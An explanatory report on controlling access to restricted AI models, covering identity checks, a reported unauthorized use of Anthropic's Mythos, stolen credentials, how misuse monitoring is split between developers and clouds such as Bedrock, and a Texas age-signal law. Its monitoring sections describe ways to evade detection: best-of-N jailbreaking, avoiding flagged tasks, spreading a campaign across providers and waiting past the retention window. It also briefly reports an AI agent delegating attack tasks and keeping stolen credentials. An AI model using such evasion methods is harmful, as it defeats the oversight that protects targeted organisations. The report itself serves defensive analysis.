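The applicant photographs a passport or driving licence, and the verifier's software reads the details and checks that they agree with one another. A passport's machine-readable strip, for example, has a check digit after the birthdate. To compute it, one multiplies the six digits of the date by 7, 3, 1, 7, 3 and 1, adds the results and keeps the last digit. For 15 January 1990, written as 900115, the total is 63 + 0 + 0 + 7 + 3 + 5 = 78, so the check digit is 8. This check catches misread characters and careless alterations. A competent forger can compute the correct digit, so the software also examines the image for signs of tampering.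 Many passports also contain a chip whose data the issuing state has signed cryptographically. The signed data is much harder to fake, but it helps only if the applicant has a device that can read the chip.

The applicant then takes a selfie or a short video. Software compares the face with the photograph in the document and tries to establish that a live person is in front of the camera, rather than a mask, a printed picture or a generated video. The comparison produces a similarity score, and somebody has to set the threshold for a match. Raising the threshold keeps out more impostors but also turns away more genuine applicants.

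After that, the account holder authenticates at each visit with a credential, such as a password, a code from a phone or a passkey (a cryptographic key stored on a device). A program that calls a model directly usually sends an API key, a long secret string that works for anyone who has it. Neither method normally repeats the face check. A successful login shows only that whoever logged in has the right credential. They may not be the person whose passport the verifier saw, and the login may even come from an AI agent acting on the user's behalf.

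Authorisation determines what a logged-in account may do, including which models it can use and whether their safeguards are switched on.

If Bloomberg's source is right, a stricter identity check would not have prevented the unauthorised access to Mythos. The contractor's worker was a real person with permission to evaluate Anthropic's models, and the login presumably worked as intended. The failure was mainly in authorisation, because an account meant for some models could also reach one its holder was not supposed to use. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos* draws the usual lesson that third-party accounts should have only the access they need for their work. A contractor hired to evaluate one model would then have access to that model only, and would lose it when the job ended.

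Authorisation is also the step a developer controls most. Even if an outside verifier examines passports and an employer manages its staff's logins, the developer can still check every request against its own list of who may use which model. Anthropic was therefore responsible for preventing part of the Mythos failure, unless it had left that list to the vendor too. Neither Anthropic nor Bloomberg has published anything that establishes whether it did.

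### What the verifier tells the developer

An outside verifier typically returns a result and a few details. A date of birth or an age estimate is enough for an age check. A developer controlling access to a restricted model would also want a name and a country, to check against sanctions lists or people it had already banned.

The verifier usually withholds the images and much of its reasoning. If the developer sees only "passed", it can't tell an excellent match from one that barely cleared the threshold. It also can't tell how often the verifier accepts forgeries, because nobody knows how many of the accepted documents were forged. The developer could find out by submitting fake documents with the verifier's agreement, but few published accounts of these services mention such tests.

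When the verifier turns away genuine applicants, they complain and the developer loses customers. Impostors who get through don't complain. A verifier that gradually relaxed its threshold would therefore seem to be improving, because complaints would fall and approvals would rise, even as the safeguard got weaker.

### Trusted-access programmes

A trusted-access programme gives vetted users a model that is more capable or less restricted than the one the public gets. Project Glasswing is one example. OpenAI started another, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026 and opened it to individuals as well as companies.

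Vetting companies rather than individuals changes whom the developer depends on. With an individual, the developer relies on whoever checked the person's identity document. With a company, the developer can confirm that the company exists and has good reason to want the model, but the company then decides which employees get a login, how they log in and how quickly employees who leave lose access. For example, Anthropic could pick Microsoft or Apple as a partner with some confidence, but it could hardly vet every engineer there.

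David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the 40 or so companies probably had access, which made a leak nearly inevitable. A simple calculation supports his conclusion. If 2,000 people have access and each independently has a one-in-1,000 chance per year of losing or sharing a credential, the chance that at least one of them does so within a year is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. Both numbers are invented, but a leak would still be likely after fairly large changes to either.

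The reported leak, however, came from a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models, not from the group Lindner was worried about. Nobody has reported that this contractor was one of the chosen partners. Anthropic had selected its customers carefully, but a supplier's staff could also access the same model. Any count of the people with access to a restricted model has to include testers, data suppliers and their subcontractors, who may not be listed as programme members.

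Lindner also concluded that if a random Discord group had got in, China already had too, but the Mythos case is not evidence that China has. The group had an insider with a working account, and a foreign intelligence service would also need an insider or some other way in. The worry is still reasonable, because such a service is certainly better at recruiting insiders than a group of hobbyists.

Vetting applicants is harder in biology than in cybersecurity. A model that helps a vaccine researcher understand how a virus infects cells might also help someone who wants to make the virus more dangerous. A passport can confirm an applicant's name but not their intentions. A developer would also need to know where applicants work, what their laboratory does and whether someone there oversees the research. Evidence of this comes from universities and companies, so the developer depends on them as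 well as on the identity verifier.

When an identity check produces no result, a trusted-access programme can deny access (fail closed) without doing much harm, since the applicant can still use the ordinary models. But a security researcher whose country's documents the verifier doesn't support may have no way into the programme, while attackers elsewhere improve their tools.

### Stolen and shared credentials

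A correct identity check ties an account to a real person at one moment. If a thief later copies that person's API key, the developer's records still show a verified customer, and the developer trusts the thief as much as the customer. The check may even increase the risk if the developer relaxes its other safeguards for verified users, because a thief can then do more with a stolen key than with an anonymous account.

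The LiteLLM malware shows how easily an honest and careful person can lose a credential. Some victims had installed an ordinary update to a popular package, and others had software that installed LiteLLM automatically. LiteLLM told everyone who had installed the malicious versions to treat every credential on the affected machine as stolen and to replace it. Users who had set their software to keep a specific clean version, instead of accepting the newest one, were safe.

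Developers can make stolen keys less useful by having them expire after an hour or work only from a particular company's network. A passkey that never leaves its owner's device is also difficult to steal remotely. None of these measures deals well with sharing. An employee who wants to let friends use a model can log in and hand over the keyboard, or pass on their questions and send back the answers. Repeating the face check at every login would catch some of this, but it would inconvenience everyone and create more face images that have to be stored.

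Bloomberg described something close to shared access. Its source said that one member of the group had legitimate permission to use some of Anthropic's models and that the others benefited from it. The contractor's employer might have discouraged this with contract terms and the threat of dismissal, but neither physically prevents sharing.

### What monitoring adds

A login can't show who is using an account, so a developer also has to monitor how it is used, by looking at either the content of requests or the pattern of use. The Mythos case tested these two kinds of monitoring very differently.

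Content monitoring is designed to detect harmful requests. According to Bloomberg's source, the group gave the model tasks such as building simple websites and avoided hacking, partly so that Anthropic wouldn't notice, which left nothing for a cyberattack classifier to detect. Staying hidden this way meant not using the model to hack, which is somewhat reassuring, but the group kept its access and could have used it for something worse later.

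Monitoring patterns of use helps a developer judge whether an account should be making a request at all. An alert whenever a contractor's account contacted a model outside its assignment would have caught the group on the first day, however innocent the group's questions were. Other warning signs include sudden use from several places at once, or at hours when the account's owner is normally asleep. These signs are more useful for detecting thieves, who behave differently from the owner, than owners who share their accounts with a few friends. They also produce false alarms in evaluation work, because a tester's job is to use models in strange ways. A developer can learn more by comparing behaviour across many accounts, but this is harder when another company sells the model.

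Anthropic's April statement referred to "a report claiming unauthorized access", which suggests that the company learned of the problem from journalists rather than from its own monitoring, though it never confirmed this. If so, its most tightly restricted model was used regularly for two weeks without raising an alarm that anyone acted on.

Some business customers don't want the developer to keep a record of what they ask. Under zero data retention, the developer stores neither prompts nor answers after processing them. In September 2026, Anthropic introduced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse, according to *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026). This protects confidential work, but the monitor has to recognise a problem as it happens, because Anthropic can't go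 back through conversations it never stored. Anthropic found the Irregular break-ins by reviewing stored records.

### What identity checks cost in privacy

Every identity check creates sensitive data that can be stolen, as the Mercor breach shows. Mercor is a recruiter, but it collected much the same material from the people it hired as an identity verifier would. Hausfeld's *Mercor Data Breach* describes a lawsuit against the company that cites reports that the stolen data included about 3 terabytes of video and identity-verification files, including interview recordings and government identity documents. The complaint also lists 211 gigabytes of candidate records, some with Social Security numbers. The Next Web reports that a separate class action covers more than 40,000 people.

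These volumes may be too high. Hausfeld is a law firm that represents plaintiffs, and the figures closely match what Lapsus$, an extortion gang with a reason to exaggerate, claimed at the time to have taken (SANS Internet Storm Center, 2026). Mercor's letter confirms that the intruder downloaded personal information but gives no totals.

PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* reports that Mercor "strongly" disputes the "speculative claims" in the lawsuits and says it acted quickly to remedy the breach. The lawsuits also accuse the company of monitoring its contractors' computers and sharing the results with clients, so this general denial doesn't show that it disputes the theft of identity documents. Mercor fairly noted that the attack hit many companies, which it estimated at thousands. It was the first of them to admit publicly that it had suffered harm.

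The people who bore the loss had no say in any of this. An expert who sent Mercor a passport photo to get work could not have known that the company used LiteLLM, let alone that LiteLLM used Trivy. Mercor emailed them in early April about an incident and sent the letter with its findings on 25 June, nearly three months after the intruder's last day in its systems. It offered them two years of credit monitoring, but a stolen Social Security number remains useful to a fraudster for much longer, and a person whose passport photo is stolen cannot change their face.

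Such a breach can also weaken other companies' identity checks, because a photograph of a genuine passport and a video of its owner talking are what an impostor needs to attempt a document and face check. If several AI developers use document and selfie checks, one large theft weakens all of them at once, even if each developer uses a different verifier. No developer can prevent this shared-cause failure alone.

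If an outside verifier holds the identity documents, as Persona does for OpenAI, a break-in at the developer doesn't expose them. But the verifier may hold documents from many companies' users, which makes it a more attractive target. Deleting the images soon after the check reduces the damage from any later theft, but it leaves the verifier with less evidence if someone challenges a result or investigators ask who was behind an account.

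Whether an identity check is worth its drawbacks depends on what it guards. Asking a few thousand security professionals for a passport before they use a model that can break into computers seems reasonable. Asking every user of an ordinary chatbot for one would create a far larger store of documents for a smaller benefit. The Mythos group got in through a person whose identity was probably never in doubt. Limiting that person's permissions to the models they had been hired to evaluate would have been better protection, and Anthropic could have done it without collecting more documents.

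## Misuse monitoring when a model is sold through another company's cloud

Many companies that use Claude never deal with Anthropic directly because they buy it through Amazon Bedrock, a service in which Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, offers models from several developers. AWS manages the customer's account, sends the bill and handles the prompts and answers. Anthropic still wants to know whether someone is using its model to break into computers or develop a biological weapon, but the evidence passes through AWS's systems. During 2026, the companies announced three ways of dividing the work of monitoring for misuse.

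### Misuse that no single request reveals

A classifier that checks each request separately can stop someone who simply asks for malware. It does worse against best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through. If each variation has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is about 95% (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). The classifier lets the successful variation through, but anyone who could see it next to the 299 failures would recognise the attack.

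A simple count of blocked requests might catch that attack without storing any text. Espionage and extortion campaigns, which Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* also mentions, are harder to catch. Many of their steps look innocent, such as fixing a script or sorting a spreadsheet, so there may be no blocked requests to count. A monitor has to compare requests made days apart, perhaps from different accounts, so someone has to store them. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a real operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

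Stored data also helps catch thieves who use a customer's credentials, because their requests can look ordinary one at a time. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's summary of Anthropic's report of the same name, Anthropic says it has seen people use compromised accounts to attack the account owner's systems. Anthropic caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests. According to the same summary, the April access to Mythos Preview also involved an API key, which contractors at data-labelling firms got by exploiting a flaw in a data-collection platform.

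This evidence comes from Anthropic, which wants the data, and the company doesn't appear to have published how many attacks it would miss without storage. Anthropic requires 30 days of storage, but Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the company has never argued that detection needs 30 days in particular. The rule also applies only to Anthropic's most capable models, whereas the misuse cases in its September threat report, which date from December 2025 to August 2026, all involved its less capable Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models (Anthropic, 2026). The general argument for storage is still convincing, but the case for this rule depends mostly on what the stronger models might do.

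### Why banks and hospitals resist storage

A bank may use Claude to analyse a merger that only a few of its employees are allowed to know about. If Anthropic stores the prompts and its staff can read some of them, a new outside company is handling the bank's secrets. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the bank then has to notify its customers, rewrite contracts and satisfy its rules on storing and auditing sensitive data.

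US hospitals need a specific agreement with any outside company that handles patient records for them. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* quotes a user with health data who used Bedrock because they had such an agreement with AWS, and who wanted to know whether Anthropic would sign one too. European companies worried about the CLOUD Act, which lets US authorities demand data from American companies. AWS is also an American company, which weakens that objection.

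Stored text can also be stolen or demanded by a court. In the *New York Times* copyright case, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* cites OpenAI's statement that the order did not affect customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had never kept their data. The same article reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because this would have exposed its private questions.

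Most of these customers accept monitoring in principle but, according to Help Net Security, objected to the choice of reviewer. Banks already watch their own employees for misconduct, and their reviewers have the training and clearance to read confidential material.

### What changed on Bedrock in 2026

Until June 2026, AWS promised Bedrock customers that model developers would never see their prompts or answers. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5 but more safeguards. For models of this class, Anthropic required that prompts and answers be stored for 30 days on every platform and allowed for human review. To use Fable 5 on Bedrock, a customer had to choose a setting called `provider_data_share`. AWS warned in its launch post that "your data will leave AWS's data and security boundary".

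It isn't clear that AWS ever shared anything under this rule. Anthropic's help page contradicted the launch post by stating that data retained through Bedrock stays in AWS, and it still said so in July. Chris Farris of Securosis, a cloud security research firm, noticed the conflict in June and suggested that both statements could be true if AWS stored the text and Anthropic's classifiers and reviewers read it there.

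AWS also had little time to share content at first. On 12 June, it announced that Anthropic had asked it to withdraw both models because of a US export-control directive. The models returned on 1 July, according to the legal publication Lawfare. AWS's *Data retention*, in a copy from 23 November, states that Bedrock does not share content with developers "today", even for customers who still have the June setting. The word "today" does not rule out sharing in July and August. Neither company appears to have confirmed a transfer, so AWS probably obtained permission to share and never used it. Customers who gave that permission in June had no way to know whether AWS had used it.

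The second arrangement was in place by early September, when IT Brief Australia reported a new setting, `aws_review`, alongside the release of Fable 5.1. AWS now stores the text for up to 30 days and does any human review itself. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* states that automated systems analyse all the stored traffic and that AWS staff may review what a classifier flags. AWS does not share the text with Anthropic, so Anthropic cannot repeat or spot-check the review it requires. AWS's terms don't mention reporting the reviewers' findings to Anthropic.

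These rules apply to Bedrock but not to Claude Platform on AWS, which is Anthropic's own service, bought through an AWS account. Anthropic handles the data retained there, so two companies using the same model through AWS can have different reviewers.

Anthropic announced the third arrangement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on 1 September. Customers can keep the stored text in their own cloud account, under their own encryption keys, and automated systems scan a rolling window of it for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials. The monitor can review earlier conversations that are still in the window. When it finds something, it creates a "Safety Case" for the customer's security team. The case contains no prompts or answers, so the team must look those up in its own storage.

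A security chief at Wells Fargo said that under the arrangement the bank keeps its data "while Anthropic operates the detection". But according to Pogorelec, the cloud company operates the safeguards on Bedrock and Google Cloud. So even under EFS, a Bedrock customer relies on AWS to run the monitor correctly.

EFS reached public beta in late November. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported the change on 23 November, and *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reported the beta a day later. Eligible organisations can use EFS on Anthropic's own platform, Claude Platform on AWS, Bedrock and Google Cloud. At the time of those reports, it was not yet available on Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's equivalent of Bedrock.

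While EFS was being prepared, Anthropic gave eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and 5.1, and AWS's terms from early November extend this on Bedrock until 31 December. As a result, nobody stored the text needed to monitor these customers' use across requests, although the models supposedly require such monitoring. Anthropic presumably judged that large, regulated companies posed little risk. It may be right about their intentions, but a thief with one of their keys would get the same exemption.

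### How Bedrock blocks a model when the setting is too strict

Bedrock has four retention settings, each of which permits at least as much as the one before it, and every model has a minimum setting. The table compares Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that doesn't require storage, with the Fable models, under AWS's November documentation and without special approval.

| Customer's setting | What the customer permits | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 |
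|---|---|---|---|
| `none` | No storage | Works, nothing stored | Unavailable |
| `default` | Whatever storage the model's own policy calls for, without sharing | Works, nothing stored | Unavailable |
| `aws_review` | Storage and human review by AWS | Works, nothing stored | Works; AWS stores the text for up to 30 days and may review it |
| `provider_data_share` | Also sharing with the developer, which AWS does not do today | Works, nothing stored | Same as `aws_review` |

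A customer can apply a setting to a whole account in one region or to a single project. Bedrock uses the project's setting if it has one, otherwise the account's, and if neither has a setting, the model's default. For example, if a hospital sets its account to `none` and a developer there starts a project without changing anything, the project inherits `none`. Fable 5 needs at least `aws_review`, so Bedrock lists the model as unavailable and returns an error for any request to it.

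This safeguard fails closed, so Anthropic's newest models don't run for a customer who has refused the storage that their monitoring needs. It also prevents the hospital from accidentally letting AWS store patient records. The hospital can still use older models.

Because a project's setting overrides the account's, a hospital employee with the right permissions could bypass this protection by setting one project to `aws_review`, then start sending records to Fable 5. The hospital can prevent this with an organisation-wide policy that forbids any setting except `none`. Farris complained that in June AWS had publicised the command for turning sharing on, but had published the instructions for blocking it only later, without announcing them.

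The problem for Anthropic is that Bedrock checks the customer's permission but not whether the monitoring works. If AWS's misuse detection stopped working, the account would still be set to `aws_review` and Fable 5 would keep answering. To fail closed, Bedrock would have to block the model whenever the monitor stopped reporting, and AWS's documentation doesn't describe such a check.

### OpenAI's terms

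For OpenAI's models on Bedrock, apart from a few open-weight ones, AWS stores only the traffic that a classifier has flagged, for up to 30 days. This is much easier for a bank to accept, because AWS stores almost none of the bank's text. Eligible customers can ask AWS not to store even the flagged traffic.

Storing only flagged traffic also detects less misuse. It should be enough to expose best-of-N jailbreaking, since many of the failed attempts will have set off the classifier. It does little against a campaign made up of innocent-looking steps, because the classifier flags none of them and AWS has no stored requests to compare.

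OpenAI is developing its own way of monitoring across requests, called Private Safety Processing. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, 19 August 2026) previews the system, which resembles EFS in most respects. The customer's text stays either on infrastructure the customer controls or on OpenAI's machines, encrypted with the customer's keys, and automated systems look for patterns in it. OpenAI was testing the system with early customers and planned to start the rollout in September. The announcement covers customers of OpenAI's own API and doesn't mention Bedrock.

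The two systems differ in who learns of a problem. EFS sends its alerts to the customer, and Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention a signal to Anthropic. Under Private Safety Processing, the customer gets the full alert and OpenAI gets its category and severity. OpenAI can then act against the account without reading any of the text, and a customer who thinks this is a mistake can share the text and appeal.

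Both companies emphasise that their employees cannot see the text. But *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* points out that software has to decrypt the text to scan it. When that article appeared, neither company had explained in detail how this would work or published an independent audit. A customer who trusts the design is therefore relying on the developer's word, much as the developer relies on AWS's word about its reviews.

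### One campaign, four routes

Misuse monitoring depends heavily on who stores which data, as an imaginary extortion gang illustrates. The gang wants to break into 40 freight companies, steal their files and demand money. It has four Claude accounts, one bought from Anthropic and one on each of three clouds, and it uses each account for one step. All four accounts have the standard 30-day storage.

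| Who can look back over the step | What the gang asked for | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A list of the IT staff at 40 freight companies | Sales research |
| AWS | Repairs to a script that tries passwords on a login page | A security test |
| Google | A large folder of documents, sorted by how sensitive they are | Records management |
| Microsoft or Anthropic | Firm letters demanding payment by Friday | Debt collection |

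The last row names two companies because Anthropic's public rule specifies where retained data is stored for Bedrock and Google Cloud but not for Microsoft Foundry. In either case, nobody sees the whole campaign. Anthropic can examine only one or two of the four steps, even though its model carried out all of them.

Suppose, for illustration, that one customer in 10,000 is a criminal, and that each of the four requests is ten times as common among criminals as among honest customers. A company that sees only one request can raise its estimate that the customer is a criminal to about one in 1,000, which is far too low to justify suspending anyone. If the requests are independent, an observer who sees all four and knows they come from the same customer can multiply the odds by 10 four times, from 1 in 10,000 to about even, which is high enough to justify a closer look.

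The observer would also have to discover that the four accounts belong to one gang, and a careful gang would use different names and payment cards. Pooling the text might reveal the link, since the same 40 companies would keep appearing, but the banks and hospitals refuse to allow pooling. AWS's terms rule out giving the text to Anthropic, but they don't mention warnings that leave the text out, such as a list of companies that someone appears to be targeting. Such a warning would help here.

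EFS doesn't solve the problem either. If the gang had stolen its accounts from four EFS customers, the monitor would scan each customer's storage, find one ambiguous step in each, and might raise no alert. An alert would be most useful to the customer. A bakery, for example, would know at once that something was wrong if an alert showed that its account was being used to try passwords on a freight company's login page.

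### Who should do the reviewing

Anthropic knows its own models best. It sees new jailbreaks first and can search for them across all its direct customers. It also has the most reason to worry about misuse, because an attack carried out with Claude damages Anthropic's reputation no matter which cloud sold the access.

Anthropic's record shows why stored data is valuable and why relying on the developer alone is risky. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, from May 2025 to April 2026 its biological-misuse classifiers did not block anything in traffic from outside firms that provide human feedback on its models. In that period, about 50,000 people, vetted only by those firms, had roughly 133 million exchanges with the models. The setting that disabled the classifiers also disabled the log of what they would have flagged, so the failure went unnoticed for 11 months. Because Anthropic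 had kept transcripts, it could search them afterwards, and it found no evidence of concerning misuse.

The main objection to review by the developer is confidentiality. Anthropic limits human review to a small group of approved staff and records each access in a log that the reviewers cannot alter. This would reassure many customers, but a bank whose rules forbid outsiders from reading certain documents can't let Anthropic's staff read them, however strict the controls are.

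AWS avoids much of this problem because it already handles the customer's data under contracts that the customer's lawyers have approved. It can also see some things that Anthropic can't, such as a gang switching between Claude and an OpenAI model on Bedrock. AWS already does similar monitoring on Bedrock, where it scans images for child sexual abuse material and may report what it finds to the authorities.

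Because AWS didn't train the model, it may be slower than Anthropic to recognise a new jailbreak or a dangerous biology question. It also earns money from the customers it would have to suspend, although the same is true of Anthropic with its direct customers. The larger difficulty is that Anthropic can't tell from AWS's published terms whether two people or two hundred are checking for misuse. AWS's documentation states that its staff "may" review content, but doesn't commit to how much they will review or how quickly. When AWS finds a possible violation, it may email the address on the account to ask for an explanation. That works if an employee has misbehaved, but if the account's owner is the criminal, the email alerts them that AWS has noticed.

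The customer knows best what its own people should be doing. A bank's security team can find out with one phone call whether a suspicious script belongs to an authorised test, and it can cancel a stolen key immediately. The customer also has a strong reason to act on stolen credentials and on agents that go beyond their instructions, because it is a likely victim of both. However, Help Net Security notes that the customer now has to staff the alert queue, and that Anthropic hasn't disclosed the length of the monitoring window. An attacker who knew the window was 30 days, for example, could wait 31 days between steps.

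But sometimes the customer's own staff misuse the model. In a large bank this is manageable, because the trader who misuses the model and the analyst who reads the alert work in different departments. In a five-person company they may be the same person. Such a company would learn from its alerts which activities the monitor can detect, and could change its behavior to avoid detection. It would also control the storage and the encryption keys, so it might be able to disable the monitor by deleting data or withdrawing a key, and the freight companies in the example would bear the loss from the undetected misuse. Anthropic's announcement doesn't explain whether the model would stop working if the customer deleted the data or withdrew the key.

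Anthropic's eligibility check partly addresses the problem of dishonest customers, since Anthropic can refuse EFS to a company it knows nothing about. OpenAI's approach addresses it more directly, because a customer cannot hide the alert from OpenAI. But OpenAI has to judge the account by a label. A security firm hired to attack its clients' systems could easily produce a string of severe cyber alerts, and OpenAI would have to choose between suspending an honest customer and ignoring the alerts. Still, a label lets OpenAI ask questions, so it seems better than nothing when a customer might be hiding something.

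### The cloud company's custody of the model

All of this monitoring works only if people reach the model through an account. Anyone who stole the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, could run a copy elsewhere with no monitoring, and AI developers store and run their weights partly on other companies' machines. According to the summary in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic's security standard covers criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but excludes sophisticated insiders and states with novel attack methods. Anthropic writes that no frontier developer, itself included, can currently stop such attackers. It also expects protection to get harder as it adds computing capacity from providers whose security varies in maturity. The summary lists ten controls, including limits on how fast data can leave a system and a rule that two people must approve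 access to the weights. Anthropic redacted caveats about six of them from the public version without identifying which six. The summary doesn't include ratings for individual cloud companies, so an outsider can't tell which of them Anthropic trusts least. A senior engineer at a cloud company could plausibly count as a sophisticated insider, in which case Anthropic depends on the cloud company's hiring and supervision.

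## App store age ratings and age signals for AI chatbots

A large AI developer can bargain with the cloud companies that sell its models, but it has to accept an app store's terms largely as they are. It depends on app stores for two kinds of information about age. An age rating states the ages for which an app is suitable, and a parent might check it when deciding whether a child should have a chatbot at all. An age signal tells the app which age range a user falls into, and the developer uses it to decide which version of the chatbot a child gets. A Texas law has governed both since May 2026, although the courts have not yet settled whether it is constitutional.

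### Who decides an age rating

App stores began rating apps voluntarily. Judge Robert Pitman's December 2025 order, which blocked the Texas law for five months and is included in the *Appendix to Emergency Application for Vacatur* (2026), briefly describes how they do it. Apple has the developer fill in a questionnaire about the app's themes, then sets a rating under its own system. Google leaves ratings to developers and the International Age Rating Coalition, an outside body. Amazon uses what the developer tells it and also reviews the app. Apple's and Google's ratings therefore depend heavily on the developer's answers, and the order doesn't mention either company checking them.

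Even an honest developer may struggle to answer age-rating questions about a chatbot. The maker of a puzzle game knows what is in it, but a chatbot writes something new for each user, so its developer has to predict what the model will produce, including for teenagers trying to get around its safeguards. This is even harder for a deployer that builds its app on another company's model, because the model may change after the app is rated.

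One rating also has to cover every version of the app. ChatGPT has a version for adults and another for under-18s, so a rating that suits the teen version is accurate only if teenagers get that version. That depends on the age signal or some other way of recognising teenagers.

Chatbots' ratings have come up in the Texas litigation. Two campaign groups, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation and the Digital Childhood Institute, filed a brief listing harms to children, including chatbots that encouraged self-harm, and wrote that such harms happened "often inside apps that app stores present as appropriate and safe for young teenagers". The federal appeals court for Texas quoted this passage in *Students Engaged in Advancing Texas v. Paxton* (Fifth Circuit, 2026), the order that let the law take effect. The passage names no app, so it doesn't show whether developers gave wrong answers or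 the stores gave low ratings despite correct answers.

### What the Texas law requires

Texas passed SB 2420, the *App Store Accountability Act*, in 2025 by 30 votes to 1 in the Senate and 120 to 9 in the House. The law divides users into children (under 13), younger teenagers (13–15), older teenagers (16–17) and adults.

Suppose a 14-year-old in Houston opens an app store account and wants to download a chatbot. The store must first verify her age category using a "commercially reasonable" method, which the Act doesn't define. It must then check that her parent or guardian is an adult with legal authority over her, and link their accounts. The parent or guardian must consent separately to each download and each purchase, such as a subscription inside the app. The store must also let the chatbot's developer see the girl's age category and whether consent was given, and the developer must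 have a system that uses this information.

The developer must rate the app and everything sold inside it using the same four categories, and tell the store which content led to each rating. A store with its own rating system shows that rating to shoppers, but the Act requires the store to give parents the developer's Texas rating when asking for their consent. A chatbot could therefore have two different ratings in the same store.

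The Act doesn't specify which content suits which age. A developer breaks the rating rules by knowingly misrepresenting a rating or the reasons for it. It has a defence if it applied "widely adopted industry standards" consistently and in good faith, so a developer that honestly underestimates what its model will write to a 14-year-old is unlikely to be liable under these rules.

The Act may also leave a gap for older accounts. It requires stores to verify age when someone in Texas "creates an account", which, read literally, doesn't cover an account that a teenager opened years ago with a birth year of 1990. Pitman described the duty more broadly, as applying before anyone in Texas may download an app. If the literal reading is right, a store could comply with the Act and still send developers wrong age signals about many of its existing users.

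Chatbots also change more often than most apps. The developer must notify the store before a significant change, and the store must then ask parents again for their consent. Significant changes include collecting new kinds of data, adding advertisements and anything that "materially changes the functionality or user experience". Replacing the model behind a chatbot might qualify, since it can change how the chatbot behaves even if the app looks the same.

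Judge Pitman found this rule unconstitutionally vague and worried that Texas might apply it to something as minor as a new song in Apple Music. The Fifth Circuit thought the meaning was clear enough, and that a change is material if it could influence whether a parent lets the child keep using the app. But it also read the rule as being about changes to an app's terms of service or privacy policy. On that reading, a developer could replace its model without telling any parent, as long as it didn't change either document.

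Google warned in a court declaration that the rule might deter developers from making safety updates, because millions of minors could need parental consent again. This would be especially bad for chatbots. A developer that finds its model giving dangerous dieting advice should fix it the same day, without having to wonder whether the fix will lock out teenage users until their parents respond.

### When the signal is wrong

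Under the Act, a developer isn't liable for failing to verify a user's age if it relied in good faith on the store's information, even if that information was wrong, and otherwise complied with the verification rules. Stores have a similar defence if they consistently use widely adopted methods in good faith. So if a 15-year-old passes as an adult, the store and the developer may both have complied with the law, yet the teenager it was meant to protect gets the adult version of the chatbot.

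However, the developer's protection covers only the duty to verify ages. The Act leaves other legal remedies in place, so a family could still sue over harm that a chatbot caused.

It is also unclear what good faith means if the developer has evidence that the signal is wrong. Suppose the store reports that a user is an adult, but she keeps asking for help with ninth-grade algebra and mentions her fifteenth birthday. A developer that never analyses conversations could say that it trusted the store, but one that estimates users' ages and ignores the result would find this harder to argue. If courts took that approach without allowing for honest uncertainty, the law would discourage developers from making the age estimates that catch the store's mistakes. A better reading would require developers to act on strong evidence they already have, without punishing them for every doubtful estimate.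 No court appears to have ruled on this.

### What a developer knows once it has a signal

A signal that a user is a minor can make other laws apply to the developer. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide *Texas App Store Law Takes Effect After Fifth Circuit Stays Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the signal gives the developer "actual knowledge" that minors use its app. For an app aimed at a general audience, such as most chatbots, this knowledge can trigger the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), a federal law on collecting personal data from children under 13. It can also trigger some states' privacy laws for teenagers.

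Once the store has categorized an account as "child", a service can no longer use the excuse that it can't tell whether that user is a child. An "adult" signal is much weaker evidence of the user's age, since the person typing may not be the person whose age the store checked.

Texas also lets the developer use the signal only to enforce age protections, comply with the law, and set safety features and defaults. The developer must delete the data once it has verified the user's category. Presumably it can still leave the account in the teen version, since the Act allows age-based default settings. The deletion rule makes it harder to check the signal later. If a developer's software flags an account in March as possibly a teenager's, the signal from January should already have been deleted. The developer can request the user's current category, because stores must give developers access to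 current information, but it would struggle to study over several months how often the store's category differs from its own software's estimate.

Morrison Foerster points out a broader tension with privacy. The developer of a weather app has no particular need to know users' ages, but the Act requires the app store to collect that information and the developer to receive it. The case for collecting it is much stronger for a chatbot that will discuss sex or self-harm with an adult in ways it shouldn't with a 13-year-old.

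### The fight over the Texas law

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Apple and Google, sued in October 2025, as did the advocacy group Students Engaged in Advancing Texas. Pitman blocked the law on 23 December, nine days before it was due to take effect. The Fifth Circuit lifted the block temporarily on 28 May 2026, then lifted it for the duration of the appeal on 4 June. By then, Apple was starting to verify ages in Texas, according to Tech Times' *Apple App Store Use in Texas Begins Mandatory Age Verification* (2026).

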